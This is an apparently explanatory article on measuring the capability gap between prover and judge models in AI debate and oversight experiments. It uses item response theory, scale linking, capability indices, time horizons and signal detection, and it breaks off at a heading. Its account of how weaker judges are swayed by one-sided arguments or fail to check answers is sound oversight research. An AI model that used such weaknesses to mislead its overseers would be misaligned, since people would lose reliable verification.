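When the gap is wide, no single item measures both models well. If they are four logits apart, the prover answers an item at the judge's level correctly 98% of the time, so the item provides little information about the prover. Giving each model items near its own level is more efficient, as long as all the items come from one calibrated bank. Adaptive tests do this automatically by choosing each item according to the answers so far. Truong and colleagues report that on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark of 4,985 items, an adaptive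 test reached 95% reliability with about 31 items, while a random selection of 50 did not.

These standard errors assume local independence, which means that, given a model's ability, its answer to one item does not help predict its answer to another. Ten questions about the same story are likely to break this assumption, because a model that misunderstood the plot may get several wrong. Psychometricians treat such a group as a single unit, called a testlet. A reading test with ten questions on each of 20 stories therefore provides less evidence about ability than 200 independent questions would.

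A model that gets every item right has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score slightly more probable. A model that gets every item wrong has the same problem in the other direction. The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption made before seeing the answers about which abilities are plausible. The prior pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

The prior can then determine the gap. Suppose a prover answers 20 out of 20 items of difficulty 0 correctly. Under a normal prior with mean 0, its most probable ability is about 2.1 if the standard deviation is 1 and about 3.2 if it is 2. The wider prior alone increases the gap between the prover and any judge of fixed ability by more than a logit, and only harder items can show which estimate is closer to the truth.

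### Too few models, and too many relatives

The calculations above treat item difficulties as known. In practice they are estimates, and their precision depends mainly on how many different models have answered the items. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in these estimates fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Asking one model the same question a hundred times gives a better estimate of that model's chance of success, but it doesn't increase the number of models.

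School examiners typically have far more pupils than questions, whereas AI benchmarks usually have far more questions than models, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by simulating answers under 18,000 conditions, with realistic abilities and item properties taken from six benchmarks, and comparing four ways of fitting item response models. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The methods that did scale could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities were far from a bell curve. An experimenter who calibrates a new set of debate questions on only a dozen models could therefore get unreliable estimates.

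Calibrating on related models can also bias the difficulty estimates. Suppose that 80 of the 100 models used for calibration are fine-tuned versions of one base model, which saw little chemistry in training. The chemistry items will look harder than they are for models in general. A prover from another family will then get too much credit for answering them, and its gap to the judge will look too wide. The standard errors will also be too small, because they are calculated as if the 80 related models were independent. Takayama and Shimizu's data contained 6,544 model entries, but they caution that this is not a count of independently developed families.

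Calibration also requires a lot of data. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) points out that reliable measurement needs a large and varied bank of questions, and that calibrating each one takes answers from many test-takers. Public leaderboards already have these answers for popular benchmarks, but an experimenter may want to debate other questions.

### Using the probability of the right answer

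When few models are available, it helps to get more information from each answer. Many language models assign a probability to every option on a multiple-choice question. Ordinary marking counts two models as equally right even if one gives the right option 90% and the other gives it only 40%, with the rest spread thinly over the other options.

Takayama and Shimizu developed a method that uses these probabilities where they exist and right-or-wrong marks where they don't. Some companies do not reveal the probabilities, and models that reason before answering don't produce a simple probability for each option. The method fits one 2PL model to both kinds of data. If q is the observed response and μ is the model's prediction, each response contributes:

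−[q log μ + (1 − q) log(1 − μ)]

This is the usual formula for right-or-wrong data, except that q can be any number from 0 to 1. If a model has both right-or-wrong and fractional responses, the method gives it a single ability. The method assumes that, for a given ability and item, the two kinds of response have the same average.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, probabilities gave the most accurate results. When 100 models had only right-or-wrong marks, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 with marks. But adding a few models with marks to 100 models with probabilities made the item estimates worse at first, because the method gave the noisier data equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how noisy the simulated probabilities were, and Takayama and Shimizu chose that noise level rather than deriving it from real models.

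Takayama and Shimizu then applied the method to MMLU, using 22 models that had both probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard and right-or-wrong marks from HELM, Stanford University's evaluation project. The models' estimated abilities tended to be higher with the HELM marks than with the leaderboard probabilities, so the assumption of equal averages failed. The scoring method explains part of the difference, since a model that gives 60% to the right option on every question scores 60% by probability but 100% by its top choice. When they converted the leaderboard's probabilities into top choices, most of the difference in average scores disappeared, though individual models still differed in both directions.

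The judge in an oversight experiment is often a small open model whose probabilities anyone can read, while the prover may be a commercial reasoning model that returns only an answer. Scoring the judge by its probabilities and the prover by whether its answers are right would probably make the capability gap look wider than it is. The experimenter can avoid this by scoring both models by their answers alone, but this discards the judge's probabilities.

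### Are ability and accuracy the same thing?

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that accuracy and IRT ability rest on different theories of capability. Accuracy treats capability as average performance on a particular set of questions, while IRT treats it as a hidden quantity in a model of how answers are produced. An evaluator who switches from one to the other changes what is being measured, perhaps without noticing.

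The study tested seven open models on eight language and reasoning tasks, using several wordings of each question. Accuracy and IRT mostly ranked the models in the same order, but IRT separated them more clearly with fewer questions. IRT could also assign a model different abilities on two tasks where its accuracy was the same. One Qwen model scored the same at detecting sarcasm as at checking whether any word in a list belonged to a given category, but IRT gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

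The best reply is that a measure of ability should behave this way. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* points out that an average score confounds a model's ability with the difficulty of the test. If a judge gets 70% on easy reading questions and 70% on hard mathematics, an experimenter comparing the domains needs to know that the second score is more impressive. This reply assumes that someone has put the difficulties of both tasks on one scale, since otherwise "harder" has no definite meaning.

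The objection is stronger within a single test. If two models answer the same items and get the same number right, the Rasch model gives them the same ability, but the 2PL model may not. Takayama and Shimizu saw this in their leaderboard data, where models derived from Mistral formed a separate band on a graph of ability against average probability. When they weighted each item by its discrimination, the bands nearly merged. They note that the merging follows from how the method calculates ability and doesn't show that the families are alike. The weights depend on which models are in the matrix, so a different collection could reverse the order of the same two models.

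Jo and Wilson also question whether models' mistakes are random enough for either theory. A person who slips on one sum will probably get a similar one right, but a language model may fail consistently because of the wording of a question, the system prompt or the sampling settings. This problem affects accuracy as much as IRT, so it is no reason to go back to percentages. Jo and Wilson propose testing several wordings of each question. When measuring a capability gap, it also makes sense to test the judge and the prover under the settings they will have in the debate.

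Some psychometricians doubt that answers need a common cause. In network models, skills support one another directly, and an overall ability only summarizes the pattern. Truong and Koyejo concede that data often can't settle which view is right. Under either view, an experimenter can use the estimated gap if it predicts how the overseer and overseen models will do on new questions. The experimenter can check this by holding some questions back.

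Accuracy is enough to describe a judge's performance on one fixed set of questions, while IRT is meant for comparing gaps across different sets. Jo and Wilson don't claim that one theory is always best. Truong and colleagues stress that IRT works only if the model describes the answers correctly. If a test draws on several abilities but the model allows for only one, the estimates will be biased and the gap will again depend on the choice of questions.

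## Placing different domains on one scale

Suppose an experimenter fits separate item response models to a mathematics test and a reading test, and finds the prover two logits ahead of its judge on both. The two gaps may still differ in size, because each scale has its own origin and unit.

Each gap in ability depends on the scale's unit but not on its origin. The Rasch model fixes every discrimination at 1, which makes the unit look universal, but any real difference in discrimination between domains then appears in the abilities instead. If the mathematics items separate strong models from weak ones twice as sharply as the reading items do, a Rasch fit spreads the models twice as far apart in mathematics. A test with clearer questions and cleaner marking will therefore tend to show wider gaps in logits between the same models.

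### Linking through shared items

Two tests of the same subject can share some items, known as anchors. Suppose an old and a new mathematics test have three items in common, and separate fits give them these difficulties:

| Anchor item | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.5 |

The items are the same on both tests, so the method attributes any difference in their difficulties to the scales. The mean-sigma method finds the straight-line conversion that gives the anchors the same mean and standard deviation (SD) on both:

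A = SD(new) / SD(old) = 1.5

B = mean(new) − A × mean(old) = 1

θ(new) = A × θ(old) + B

Suppose the judge took the old test and has an ability of 0.4, while the prover took the new one and has an ability of 2.5. The difference, 2.1, is meaningless because the two abilities are on different scales. On the new scale the judge's ability is 1.5 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.6, so the gap is 0.9. If both had taken the old test, the constant B would cancel, and converting the gap to the new scale would only multiply it by 1.5.

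One outlying anchor can distort the result. If the third item had a difficulty of 3.5 on the new scale, A would rise to 2.02 and every gap converted from the old scale would grow by a third. Using many anchors reduces the effect of such errors, unless the anchors are systematically harder for one family of models than for equally able models from another.

### Linking through shared models

A mathematics test and a reading test have no items in common, but evaluators usually run the same language models on both. To put both tests on one scale, the experimenter can then apply the mean-sigma formula to the abilities of the shared models instead of the difficulties of shared items.

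*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by the research programme LASR Labs and several partners, estimates the abilities of the same models separately in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. Kimi K2 Thinking, a strong open model, is 1.48 units ahead of the much smaller gpt-oss-20b in mathematics and 1.97 units ahead in coding. The coding gap looks a third wider, but the eight models in the study's late-2025 group are also more spread out in coding, with a standard deviation of 0.84 against 0.56 in mathematics. Dividing 0.84 by 0.56 gives an A of about 1.5, so the mathematics gap is about 2.2 units on the coding scale. This is slightly wider than the coding gap, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

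This calculation assumes that both sets of results depend on the same ability. The formula converts between any two tests that the same models have taken, even unrelated ones. If mathematics and coding draw on different abilities, the converted gap shows only how far apart two models are relative to the other models. Fitting all the tests at once, with a single ability for each model, makes the same assumption more explicitly.

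Some pairs of models clearly violate it. In the LASR Labs data, MiniMax-M1 is 1.3 units ahead of DeepSeek-R1-0528 in coding but 0.3 behind in mathematics, so no single ability score can give the right gap for that pair in both domains.

### How far a general ability reaches

If one or a few abilities explained most of a model's performance, an experimenter could predict its results in domains where it had not been tested. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They ran 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They then fitted an item response model to the results of 55 models, and used the other ten models' results on a few items from some tasks to predict their accuracy on other tasks. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the models.

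Their statistical model gives each language model one general ability and three narrower ones. When they used it to run an adaptive test, its predictions for 112 unseen tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average after 16 items, and still by more than 5 points after 128. Some of this error was chance, since the researchers checked each prediction against only 128 questions. A version with a single ability predicted less accurately, and when items were chosen at random, the gap grew as the items came from a wider variety of tasks.

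Linking domains through shared models therefore has some basis, at least for the models in this dataset. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the results would hold for them too. But an error of 7 points is large for measuring a gap, since Elasky and colleagues' models were only 9 to 13 points apart on programming tasks. An experimenter who needs the gap in a particular domain should test both models there, and can use general ability as a starting estimate. Krumdick and colleagues reached the 7-point error with about 22,000 tokens per model instead of 141,000 by favoring items that were informative and used few tokens.

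### Choosing a unit for the gap

Linking provides a common scale, but the experimenter still has to choose a unit in which to report the gap. The main candidates rest on different assumptions:

| Unit | Meaning of a one-unit gap | Assumption when comparing domains |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | The prover's odds of success on an item are 2.7 times the judge's | Items in both domains separate models equally sharply |
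| Standard deviation | The prover leads by one standard deviation of a reference set of models | Models differ equally in both abilities |
| Month of frontier progress | The best models took a month to improve by that much | Progress is steady and equally fast in both domains |
| Doubling of human task time | The prover can do tasks that take people twice as long | Each doubling makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount |
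| Demand level | The prover can handle items that raters place one level higher | Levels are evenly spaced and mean the same in both domains |

Standard deviations are easy to calculate, but they depend on the choice of reference models. In the LASR Labs data, mathematics abilities range from −4.5 for MPT-30B, a 2023 model, to 1.7 for Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model, while the coding data contain no models from before 2025. Including the older models would increase the standard deviation in mathematics and make every mathematics gap look smaller, so both domains need the same reference models. Even then, if models truly vary more in mathematics than in reading, dividing by the standard deviation hides that difference.

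### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known common scale for AI models came from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They worked with total scores on benchmarks instead of answers to single items:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with three or fewer scores. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, so the links between benchmarks came from models with scores on more than one.

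As with item response models, the data don't determine the scale's origin or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability gap of one unit is therefore one logit on WinoGrande and α logits on a benchmark with slope α. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These numbers are hard to interpret alone, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing them with the gap between two familiar models. For example, o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

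The research group Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. New results can slightly shift a model's score even when its own data have not changed. Scores also have wide margins of error, and Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, with a range from 146.6 to 152.6.

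The index is convenient for picking a strong prover and a weak judge, but a general score can misstate the gap on a particular kind of task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails by 164 to 167 on an index built from software engineering benchmarks. An experimenter who relied on the overall index would assign the prover and judge roles the wrong way round for a debate about code. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their general capability predicted, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

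A high score is also weak evidence of how well a model does work that benchmarks don't cover. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, but when Hong tested them on Epoch AI's actual tasks (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), neither met the group's standard for its own employees.

### Months of frontier progress

Dividing a capability gap by the rate of progress converts it into time. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4o is 0.88 units behind GPT-5, or about 19 months at that rate, with a range of 16 to 23 months given the interval. Time is an easy unit to grasp, and it suits the practical question of how old a trusted model can be and still supervise a new one.

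A month represents more improvement when progress is faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At double the speed, the same gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 would be fewer than ten months instead of 19. The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and METR notes that much of the evidence behind it had several plausible interpretations. A gap reported in months should therefore come with the rate of progress used and the period that rate came from.

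Gaps measured in months are also hard to compare across domains. If the frontier is moving quickly in mathematics and slowly in reading, a six-month gap in mathematics may mean a much larger difference in the models' odds of success than a six-month gap in reading.

### Human task time

METR measures AI models in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which the model has an even chance of success. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of human time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported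 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. A judge with a one-hour horizon would be nearly five doublings behind a prover with a 27-hour horizon.

Hours are an attractive unit for comparing domains because an hour is the same length in all of them, but an hour of human work can be easy for AI in one domain and hard in another. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. This variation alone would not prevent the measurement of a gap, because a gap in doublings depends only on the ratio between two horizons. The measurement would work if each doubling of human time made tasks harder for AI by the same amount.

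Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI with a version of the Rasch model, then related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve, where METR had assumed a straight line. The curve was close to straight over most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A judge with a 3-minute horizon and a prover with a 30-minute horizon are therefore much closer in ability than a judge at 30 minutes and a prover at 5 hours, although the prover's horizon is ten times the judge's in both pairs.

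Nguyen and Fithian also found that the abilities from their model, once rescaled, nearly matched the horizons from the straight-line method, so METR's chart may measure ability better than it measures human time. To measure a gap, it is probably safer to use the abilities directly and mention hours only to help readers picture them. Ho and colleagues' results support using hours as a rough translation, since their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in log time horizon among the models they checked.

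Some errors in the human times cancel when the experimenter compares two models. If METR's professionals were all slower than typical experts by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and the ratios between horizons would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. An error that grows with task length would not cancel, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether the harder tasks had gone to stronger professionals.

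The choice of tasks also affects the measured gap between models. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, so the gap between GPT-5 and these older models widened by 1.3 to 1.9 doublings. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less, which narrowed such gaps slightly.

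Human time also needs to predict success within each domain. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between the two on video-understanding tasks, where a time horizon has little meaning. Even in software, human time poorly predicts whether a model will succeed at a given task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third and always fails at another third. An experimenter who picked debate questions by human time alone would get many that were trivial for the prover and many that were far too hard.

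### Rating what an item demands

Researchers could tie an ability scale to many outside measures besides human time. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation*, rate what each item requires, such as specialist knowledge or reasoning, against written descriptions of each level. Krumdick and colleagues summarize the data as covering 15 models and 16,108 items from 63 tasks. A model's reasoning ability can then be defined as the level of reasoning demand at which it has a 50% chance of success.

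This approach would solve two problems with linking. A mathematics item and a reading item can both be rated for reasoning, so comparing the domains requires neither shared items nor the assumption that one ability drives performance in both. Adding new models does not change an item's rating, so the scale stays fixed as models improve.

However, the method relies on the ratings. Nguyen and Fithian propose checks for any outside measure of this kind, including whether it means the same thing across tasks, predicts difficulty, and has equal steps that represent equal differences. Within one domain, an experimenter can plot the items' estimated difficulties against their ratings and look for flat stretches like the one between 2 and 30 minutes. It is harder to check that a step from level 2 to level 3 is the same size in reading and mathematics, because comparing the two slopes already requires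 a common unit. The assumption that the steps are equal across subjects therefore depends on how well the level descriptions carry over from one subject to the other.

### Linking generations of models

An experiment may pair a judge with a prover from a later year, and the prover may solve nearly everything on the tests that suited the judge. The LASR Labs study dealt with this by linking models through test items whose properties it held fixed.

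The researchers first fitted a statistical model with difficulty, discrimination and a guessing floor to all the AI models' answers in a domain. They then divided the AI models into half-year groups. For each group, they excluded saturated items, which the three strongest AI models of the previous half-year had all solved. They measured ability on the remaining items, keeping each item's parameters at their original values. These fixed items act as anchors that put the half-year groups within a domain on one scale, provided that an item is equally hard for equally able AI models of different generations. The four domains still have separate scales.

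In the study's main experiment, the researchers tested what an evaluator could do with only saturated items, on which scores no longer distinguish the models. They gave several prediction methods only transcripts of correct solutions to such items. The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model read two correct solutions to the same problem and guessed which came from the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons between older models of known ability to learn how these guesses related to differences in ability, then used comparisons with a new model to place it on the scale.

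In estimating the abilities of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26. The baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of the older ones, had an error of 1.37, or 5.3 times as much. The other methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01. In units of ability, the typical error was about 0.5 for pairwise judging and 1.2 for the baseline, but 0.5 is still about a third of the gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-20b in mathematics.

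The method worked best in coding and cybersecurity, the only domains where its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant. In mathematics it did not beat the baseline in three of the five periods tested. Coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as those subjects' own transcripts did. Predictions in the other direction were much worse, and using mathematics transcripts to predict coding ability produced 18 times as much error as using coding transcripts.

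The worst failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models in the study. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five such models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, while their predictions for three ordinary models were fairly accurate. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the squared error, but the change was not statistically significant. Anyone using this method to set up an oversight experiment would have underestimated the gap between an older judge and a reasoning prover by two or three units.

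Distance alone doesn't seem to explain the failure, because the error of pairwise judging did not grow across the later groups as new models moved further beyond the strongest older one. In early 2025, the way models solved problems changed, so the appearance of a solution no longer had the same relationship to the ability of the model that wrote it. The judges' comparisons could also be superficial. On one physics question with two correct solutions, they preferred the one with an explicit derivation, and none noticed that the derivation contained a mistake.

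## The ability to judge and the ability to solve

Time horizons, capability indices and benchmark abilities all describe how well a model solves problems. A judge in a debate has to decide whether someone else's answer is right. A model that solves problems better may not judge answers better by the same amount, so experimenters need to estimate judging ability separately instead of relying on problem-solving benchmarks to measure the gap.

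### Why solving is a poor substitute for judging

When a problem has only one right answer, anyone who can solve it can also check a proposed answer by solving the problem and comparing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) sets out this argument formally. On such problems, the ability to judge is at least as great as the ability to solve. It can be greater, because people can often check an answer they couldn't have found, such as a completed sudoku.

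When a problem has many right answers, being able to solve it doesn't guarantee being able to judge someone else's answer. A programmer who can write one working program may be unable to tell whether a very different program works. Solving can even be easier than judging, since the solver needs only one answer that works, while the judge may be given an answer that is almost right.

Studies have found that language models are better at judging answers than producing them in some cases and worse in others. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. They agreed with human annotators on a larger share of the steps than they had got right. This is evidence of skill at checking, because a model that approved every step would have agreed with the annotators only on the steps it got right. On factual questions the advantage is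 less reliable. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one evaluation in which a Qwen model was no better at verifying facts than at producing them, and another study with cases where models were better at producing answers than verifying them.

A model can be much better at judging solutions than at solving the problems itself, so its solving score can be a poor guide to its usefulness as a judge. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles. When it judged a stronger model's solutions to the same puzzles, it was right 76% of the time from the solution alone and 92% of the time after a debate. It would have been right 62.5% of the time if it had accepted every solution.

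Testing a model on pairs of answers may overstate how well it would judge one answer at a time. When the model knows that exactly one of two answers is right, it can pick the more plausible one, but when it sees a single answer, it must decide whether that answer is good enough.

### Sensitivity and leniency

Two judges can make the same number of mistakes for different reasons. One may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, while the other can tell them apart but rejects too many. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these faults. In this theory, the judge forms an impression of how suspicious each answer looks and rejects every answer beyond some cut-off. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but some right answers look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

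Let H be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and F the share of right answers that it rejects. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and right answers. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. A negative c means a strict judge and a positive c a lenient one. Here are three invented judges, each facing equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

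| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| B | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | −1.0 | 74% |
| C | 74% | 26% | 1.3 | 0 | 74% |

Judges B and C are equally accurate, but B is as sensitive as A and is just too strict. Changing B's instructions might raise its accuracy to 84%, whereas C would have to get better at spotting errors. Accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If three quarters were correct, B's accuracy would fall to 62% and C's would stay at 74%.

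If the judges instead chose between a right and a wrong answer, strictness would no longer matter, though a habit of favoring whichever answer comes first would still lower their accuracy. Under the usual assumptions of the theory, A would then be right 92% of the time. Replacing z with log-odds in the formula for d′ gives a sensitivity in logits, which is about 3.3 for A.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to five language models that judged restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one, and the judges always saw the review that revealed the problem. The study varied only the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation, from none to a long one that described every check. The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations throughout. As the accounts grew longer,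 the share of good recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, while the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58.

The sensitivity figures are rough because the judges missed so few errors, and subtler errors might have given a different result. The effect also varied widely between models. Two Claude Opus models changed little, while a Qwen model went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to 96%. For debate, this means a prover's text can make a judge stricter or more lenient without changing how well the judge can detect errors. An experimenter should therefore measure the judge on transcripts like those in the experiment, not only on bare answers.

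*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines leniency as the judge's average score minus the correct average score. Under this definition, a judge that accepts ten wrong answers and rejects ten right ones has a leniency of zero, the same as a judge that makes no mistakes. Reports of leniency also need to include the rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

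Sampling settings can change both a model's sensitivity and its criterion, which is how lenient its judgments are. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions in 168,000 trials. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed the criterion and increased sensitivity.

### Five pairs of provers and judges

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The prover wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the prover acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model, decided whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the judge saw arguments only from the prover. All the models saw the same problem and solution, and none had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen, so this was a fairer baseline than the usual consultancy.

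Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepted all of Qwen3.5-122B's programs would be 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 42%.

| Prover / judge | Task | Solve rates | Gap in logits | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.40 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
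| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.55 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.38 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 2.46 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 1.33 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |

The gaps in logits come from converting each solve rate to log-odds and subtracting, and are not Elasky and colleagues' own figures. This method probably makes the gaps too small. The puzzle gaps and the code gaps are on different scales.

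The three code pairs took the same problems, so it is reasonable to compare them. Debate added 14 points at a gap of 0.40 but nothing at 0.38 or 0.55. With fewer than a thousand problems, these gaps are too close together to rank with confidence, but that strengthens the point that pairs with nearly the same gap in solving can benefit very differently from debate.

Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. The share of verdicts in which judges accepted a wrong solution was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, and the share in which they rejected a right one was about the same. If the verdicts are used as rewards, reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

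#### The gap that sorted the cases

Elasky and colleagues first looked at the generator-verifier gap, which is how much better the prover is at checking solutions than at producing them. Provers that solved 60% to 74% of the problems correctly judged 76% to 91% of the solutions they checked. The gap was positive in all five pairs, including the two where debate did nothing, so it could not explain why debate had an effect in only some of them. A prover may be much better at checking than at solving and still not help a judge that checks just as well.

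The critic-judge gap did separate the cases. It compares how well the critic classifies solutions with how well the judge does so when it sees only the solution. Critic and judge classify the same solutions, which puts them on a common scale with no need for linking. Elasky and colleagues measured this gap in macro-F1. The error counts in their appendix also make it possible to work out approximate sensitivities, which they don't report:

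| Prover / judge | Critic minus judge, macro-F1 points | Critic's d′ | Judge's d′ | Verification without a critic | Verification with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 19 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 61–67% | 25–53% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | −6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
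| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 98–100% | 100% |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly more sensitive than the judge. Among those three, the size of the gap in sensitivity doesn't predict the size of the gain. The puzzle figures are also imprecise. The Gemini critic's 3.0, for example, depends on a single correct solution that it rejected.

The gpt-oss pair also shows why sensitivity and leniency are worth separating. Elasky and colleagues describe its critic-judge gap as slightly negative, but the gap calculated from their counts is about six points of macro-F1. The critic and judge differed little in sensitivity, but the critic was more lenient and endorsed more than half of the wrong programs.

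One-sided argument changed both d′ and c for Claude Opus 4.5. When this judge saw only the solution, its d′ was about 0.6 and its c was close to neutral. After the prover explained the solution, d′ was about 1.2 and c was above 1, which is very lenient. The explanation helped the judge recognize correct solutions but also made wrong ones more convincing. False rejections fell from 21% of all verdicts to 2.5%, and false acceptances rose from 16% to 28%.

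#### Did the judges check anything?

A better critic doesn't help a judge who ignores the evidence. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking itself, such as tracing the program on an input. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges nearly always checked. In the other two, they checked less once a critic had spoken, and often just repeated the participants' claims.

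In one programming problem, the task was to find the smallest number of points that must be blocked on a grid. The gpt-oss prover's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to this input but misstated the program's output. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence. In a problem about trees, the Qwen3.5-35B judge first accepted a wrong program after testing it on easy inputs. But when the critic argued that the program's lower limit was too low, the judge made up a new input, traced the program and found the error.

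These rates come from Claude Opus, which read the transcripts and filled in a questionnaire, and no human checked its ratings. Each rate for a code pair has a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points. The fall from 82% to 16% is too large to be explained by this margin, but smaller differences may not be meaningful.

#### A stronger judge and a simpler prompt

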